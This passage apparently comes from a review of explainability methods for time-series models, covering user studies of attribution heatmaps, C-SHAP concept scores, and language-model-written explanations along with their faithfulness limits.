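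The researchers built each heatmap from the bump's true position and added noise and smoothing to make it look like a real attribution map. Four groups of participants saw heatmaps that overlapped the bump by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. The researchers reduced the overlap by shifting the highlighted stretch sideways by about 4, 9 and 13 steps. Participants could use the heatmap to find where to look but not to tell the class, because the bump's position was unrelated to its direction. They had to look at the line under the colour and learn that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

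The 200 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. In 20 training trials, they guessed the AI's decision and then saw the answer. In the 20 test trials that followed, they got no answers. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Afterwards, they described the pattern that they thought the AI used:

| Overlap with the bump | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern | Named no pattern |
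|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

People made about 14 correct predictions out of 20 with a perfect heatmap, and between 10 and 11 with one that had 55 percent overlap. Their accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 percent overlap than at 100. Going from 70 to 55 percent made little difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop in accuracy of 0.10 or more. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 0.066 and a 95 percent confidence interval from a drop of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. The results suggest a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent, but the study cannot locate it more precisely.

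Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With a perfect heatmap, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 predictions right, a score that about one person in 170 would reach by guessing. Most of the other 28 were much closer to chance. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, nobody got more than 15 right. A less accurate heatmap mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the task.

The way the heatmaps moved may explain why a modest shift did so much harm. At 55 percent overlap, a highlight too far left covers the first half of the bump, where an upward bump rises. A highlight too far right covers the second half, where a downward bump rises. The direction of the shift varied at random, so a highlighted rise could belong to either class, and anyone who tried to learn from slopes got contradictory feedback. Baer and colleagues leave open whether the shifted heatmaps contained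 too little information or drew attention to the wrong place. A group without heatmaps would have helped to distinguish these two explanations, but the study did not include one.

### Predicting well for the wrong reason

Of the 23 people who predicted well with a perfect heatmap, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words. Others may have learned to link a highlighted shape with a class without understanding the rule accurately. The written answers were also hard to classify, and the two researchers who classified them initially agreed on 86.5 percent.

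Conversely, in the 85 percent group, only 8 of the 17 people who named the right pattern got 16 or more predictions right. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, for instance by writing that the AI focused on the hot areas. They may have had trouble with the display itself.

People who can predict a model's output may still misunderstand the reason for it, which matters in unusual cases. A cardiologist might believe that a network responds to tall QRS complexes when it responds to wide ones. The cardiologist will predict the network's output well as long as the tall complexes are also wide, but will be wrong about a patient whose complex is tall and narrow.

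It is hard to say how far these results apply to real models and real users. The task had one channel, one bump and one simple rule, and participants could not use any expertise. A cardiologist looking at ECG heatmaps might do much better, or might read a familiar reason into a heatmap that shows something else. Real attribution maps also contain other kinds of errors, such as scattered false highlights. The simulated AI was always right, but a real network may rely on electrical noise. A correct explanation would then highlight the noise rather than signs of disease, and the study does not show how people would react to that.

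### What people say about their own understanding

Asking people whether an explanation helped is quicker than testing what they learned from it. Saluja, Malhi and colleagues took the quicker approach in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), using forecasts of the number of sales deals a Helsinki consultancy would close each month. They split 60 people, mostly young and university-educated, into three groups of 20, and each person judged ten forecasts. One group saw a chart of LIME scores with each forecast, another saw estimated Shapley values from SHAP, and the third saw no explanation.

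People called the LIME chart helpful in 86 of 200 cases and the SHAP chart in 82, so "no" was the more common answer for both. People given no explanation said they understood the forecast in 7 of 200 cases. Saluja and colleagues conclude that the explanations greatly helped, but the groups answered different questions. People with a chart said whether it had helped them understand the forecast, while people without one said whether they could understand it. Someone can find a chart helpful and still misunderstand the model. The group without a chart saw only a list of rescaled sales figures and a result, so it is unsurprising that they nearly always answered no.

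The charts also disagreed. In explaining the December 2018 forecast, LIME ranked the hours that sales staff spent in meetings first and gave them a strongly negative effect. SHAP ranked the previous month's meetings about top clients first, and all five of its highest-ranked factors raised the forecast. Each chart may be right by its own definition, since the two methods make different comparisons, but a sales manager would draw different conclusions from them. Participants rated the two methods almost equally, so their ratings don't show which account was closer to what the model did.

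Saluja and colleagues considered forward simulation but rejected it because they thought it unreasonable to ask people to guess an exact number. Participants could instead answer easier questions, such as whether the forecast will be above or below last month's figure, or which of two forecasts belongs to a given explanation.

In the experiment with the hidden bump, 59 percent of people with a perfect heatmap agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37 percent of those whose heatmap had 55 percent overlap, although on average they predicted hardly better than a coin toss. The five ratings in the questionnaire correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24). Among people with perfect heatmaps, the correlation with accuracy rose to between 0.28 and 0.43, but it was close to zero for those who got fewer than 16 predictions right. The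 ratings were therefore least informative about the people who had misunderstood the AI.

Chung and colleagues ran a user study of SpectralX, which finds important frequencies at particular times, and asked people which explanations they preferred. To spare participants from reading a spectrum, they removed the top-ranked feature and drew the result as an ordinary line chart. Twenty graduate students in machine learning ranked four explainers on 19 classes from seven datasets. The researchers' own combined method came first in 46.6 percent of cases, LIME and SHAP in 22.9 percent each, and RISE in 21.6 percent. The shares add up to 114 percent because the students could declare ties, so four equally popular methods would each have had 28.5 percent.

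The students clearly preferred the new method, but their preference is harder to interpret. They ranked the explanations by how well they captured the essence of each class. That tests whether an explanation fits the data, but a classifier may rely on something that isn't typical of the class. Chung and colleagues also left out two datasets because the important features were too hard to tell apart. One of them contains engine noise, for which frequency explanations should be especially useful. The study therefore shows what people prefer when the explanations are already fairly readable.

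Specialists' opinions have the same weakness. The four clinicians who rated the feature labels in Yeo and colleagues' dictionary judged whether the labels made sense. A stronger test would give cardiologists real heartbeats with their maps, hide the classifier's output, and count how often they predict it correctly. It should include beats the classifier gets wrong, since those are the cases where an explanation could prevent harm.

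### Trend, level and scale instead of time points

One remedy is to do some of the reader's work in advance and score properties that already have names. In Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025)'s method, *C-SHAP for time series*, the players in the Shapley game are six concepts instead of stretches of time. It splits a series as follows:

$$x_t = \text{trend}_t + \text{bias} + \text{scale} \times (\text{low}_t + \text{variance}_t \times \text{high}_t)$$

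The method extracts the parts from left to right:

1. Fit a straight line to the series. Its slope gives the trend.
2. Subtract the trend. The average of the remainder is the bias, or level.
3. Subtract the bias. The largest absolute value that remains is the scale. Divide by it.
4. Extract the slow changes with a wavelet filter. These are the low-frequency part.
5. Measure how much the rest fluctuates within a sliding window. This gives the variance, which shows how the strength of the fast changes varies over time.
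6. Whatever is left is the high-frequency part.

For example, the best-fitting line through the series (13, 9, 11, 19) rises by 2 per step, so the trend is (0, 2, 4, 6) and the remainder is (13, 7, 7, 13). Subtracting the bias of 10 leaves (3, −3, −3, 3), so the scale is 3 and the shape is (1, −1, −1, 1). To find out what the scale contributes, the method replaces it with the scale of a training series. If that scale is 1, the model receives (11, 11, 13, 17), which has the same trend, bias and shape but smaller swings.

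C-SHAP runs the model on every combination of kept and replaced concepts, taking replacements from 100 random training series. Six concepts have 64 combinations, so C-SHAP can compute exact Shapley values in about 6,400 runs without sampling combinations.

Jutte and colleagues tried C-SHAP on recurrent networks. One network predicted how long a simulated aircraft engine would last from 100 readings of its compressor outlet pressure. C-SHAP gave most of the credit to the trend, whereas scores for single time points spread that credit thinly across the readings. Another network used a motion sensor above the knee to tell standing, walking, sitting and lying apart. It relied mostly on the bias and the scale, which makes sense because the average reading reflects the angle of the leg, and walking produces larger swings than the other activities.

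The names are easy to read, but they depend on how the method splits the series. For one knee recording, C-SHAP ranked scale (the size of the swings) first. When Jutte and colleagues used a standard wavelet decomposition instead, a slow component ranked first, and the component with the fast swings scored low. Wavelets divide scale among several components, so none represents it alone. The team chose the filter threshold and window size by eye, and they note that extracting the parts in a different order could change the explanation.

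The six concepts also leave out position, so none of them describes the rule of a classifier that detects one upward or downward bump, like the simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' experiment. C-SHAP would divide the credit among concepts such as bias and low frequency, giving the reader a clear but wrong idea of the rule. Kuschel and colleagues' named components for wearable sensors have a similar weakness. Jutte and colleagues did not test whether people understand their explanations and call for a study with experts and lay users.

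### Explanations in words

Another remedy is to have a language model turn the scores into sentences. A homeowner would struggle to interpret "lag 1: +0.23", but can understand that last week's high consumption raised the forecast. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this process matter. They trained four forecasting models on weekly electricity use in a French household. Three language models then wrote 660 explanations of the forecasts, using eight styles of prompt. Some prompts included SHAP or LIME scores, and others included no attribution scores.

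Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5. These are the averages, without the texts for a classical statistical forecaster that had no attributions:

| Attributions given to the writer | Accuracy | Use to lay readers | Use to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
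| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

The judges gave nearly the same scores to explanations written with and without attributions. The only significant difference was in the score for experts, and it was small. Without attributions, the language model writing the explanations still had the forecast, the input values and the forecaster's error rates. Given a winter date and a high reading the week before, it can easily write that cold weather keeps consumption up. But it has no information about which inputs the forecaster relied on, so it can name the right ones only by luck.

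The choice of model to write the texts mattered much more. DeepSeek-R1's texts averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's averaged 4.29, and those by Llama-3, a small open model, averaged 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, so a preference for its own style may explain part of its lead, and newer models could rank differently. The study had no human readers. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of the texts, not whether they help anyone make better decisions.

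A sentence such as "next week's consumption will be high because last week's was high" can succeed or fail in three separate ways:

| Property | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the data | Was last week's consumption high? | Look it up |
| Faithful to the model | Does the forecast fall if last week's value is lower? | Run the forecaster again |
| Convincing | Do readers accept the reason? | Ask them |

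If consumption was high but the forecaster used only the time of year, a sentence attributing the forecast to high consumption is grounded in the data and probably convincing, but it is not faithful to the forecaster.

### Tying each claim to evidence

Language models sometimes invent reasons. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) try to prevent this by limiting the model to evidence that a reader can check. They collect the reasons that human analysts gave in past reports, keeping only those they can link to a passage in the report. They group similar reasons into themes, such as unemployment, and find data series or news articles for each theme. A program summarises the trends, seasonal patterns and recent changes in each series, and the language model writes the explanation from these summaries.

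A second program breaks the finished text into claims of the form "a change in X caused by Y" and compares them with a list of accepted rules. One rule is that a lasting rise in interest rates pushes share prices down. If a claim contradicts a rule, the language model has to revise the text.

In a test on forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 share index, adding the summaries of the series cut the measured contradictions from 0.087 to 0.065. A language-model judge rated the human analysts' reports more persuasive than GPT-4o-mini's texts in 70 percent of comparisons. It never rated them more persuasive than texts by o3, a stronger reasoning model, but this result is based on only five texts.

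Financial experts also read some of the texts and generally found them coherent and well grounded. Analysts at Vortexa, a company that supplies the freight data, compared o3's explanations of freight-rate forecasts with those of human analysts and liked both about equally. Neither group had to predict what the forecaster would do with different inputs.

These checks cover grounding and persuasiveness, but none of them involves the forecasting model. The system receives a forecast and looks for evidence that supports it. If the forecaster only continued last month's trend, the text could still cite correct employment figures as support. The check for contradictions can also remove a faithful explanation. Suppose a forecaster has wrongly learned that share prices rise with interest rates. A text that reported this would fail the check, and the language model would have to replace it with a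 more sensible reason that the forecaster did not use, so an investor would have no warning of the error.

### Describing an anomaly without explaining the detector

*AXIS* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about a chosen stretch of a single-channel series. The system gives a language model the values in the stretch as text, a learned summary of how the stretch fits into the whole series, and a general hint about the task. Lan and colleagues trained it on artificial series with planted anomalies, such as spikes and sudden changes of level, and paired each series with a copy that had no anomaly.

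A language-model judge gave AXIS's open-ended answers an average score of 3.02. The best comparison method, a language model that received the full series as text, scored 2.86, and GPT-4o scored 2.68 when given a chart of the series. Human evaluators also ranked AXIS's answers first. Without the summary of the whole series, AXIS's score on true-or-false questions fell from 3.65 to 2.44.

AXIS explains why a stretch is unusual without examining the detector that raised the alarm. In one example, it correctly describes a stretch with strong swings as part of the series' normal rhythm. If a detector had flagged that stretch, an engineer could infer from the description that the alarm was probably false, but not why the detector had made the mistake or when it might do so again. For that, the engineer needs scores computed from the detector itself.

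A language model can describe those attribution scores, but somebody has to check that the text depends on them. One way is to give the language model the attributions of a different forecast and see whether people rate the text lower. If the ratings stay the same, the raters are judging the writing rather than how well it matches the attributions. Another way is to have people predict the forecasting model's output from the text alone, as Baer and colleagues did with heatmaps. Text based on the wrong attributions should then lead to worse predictions, however well it reads.
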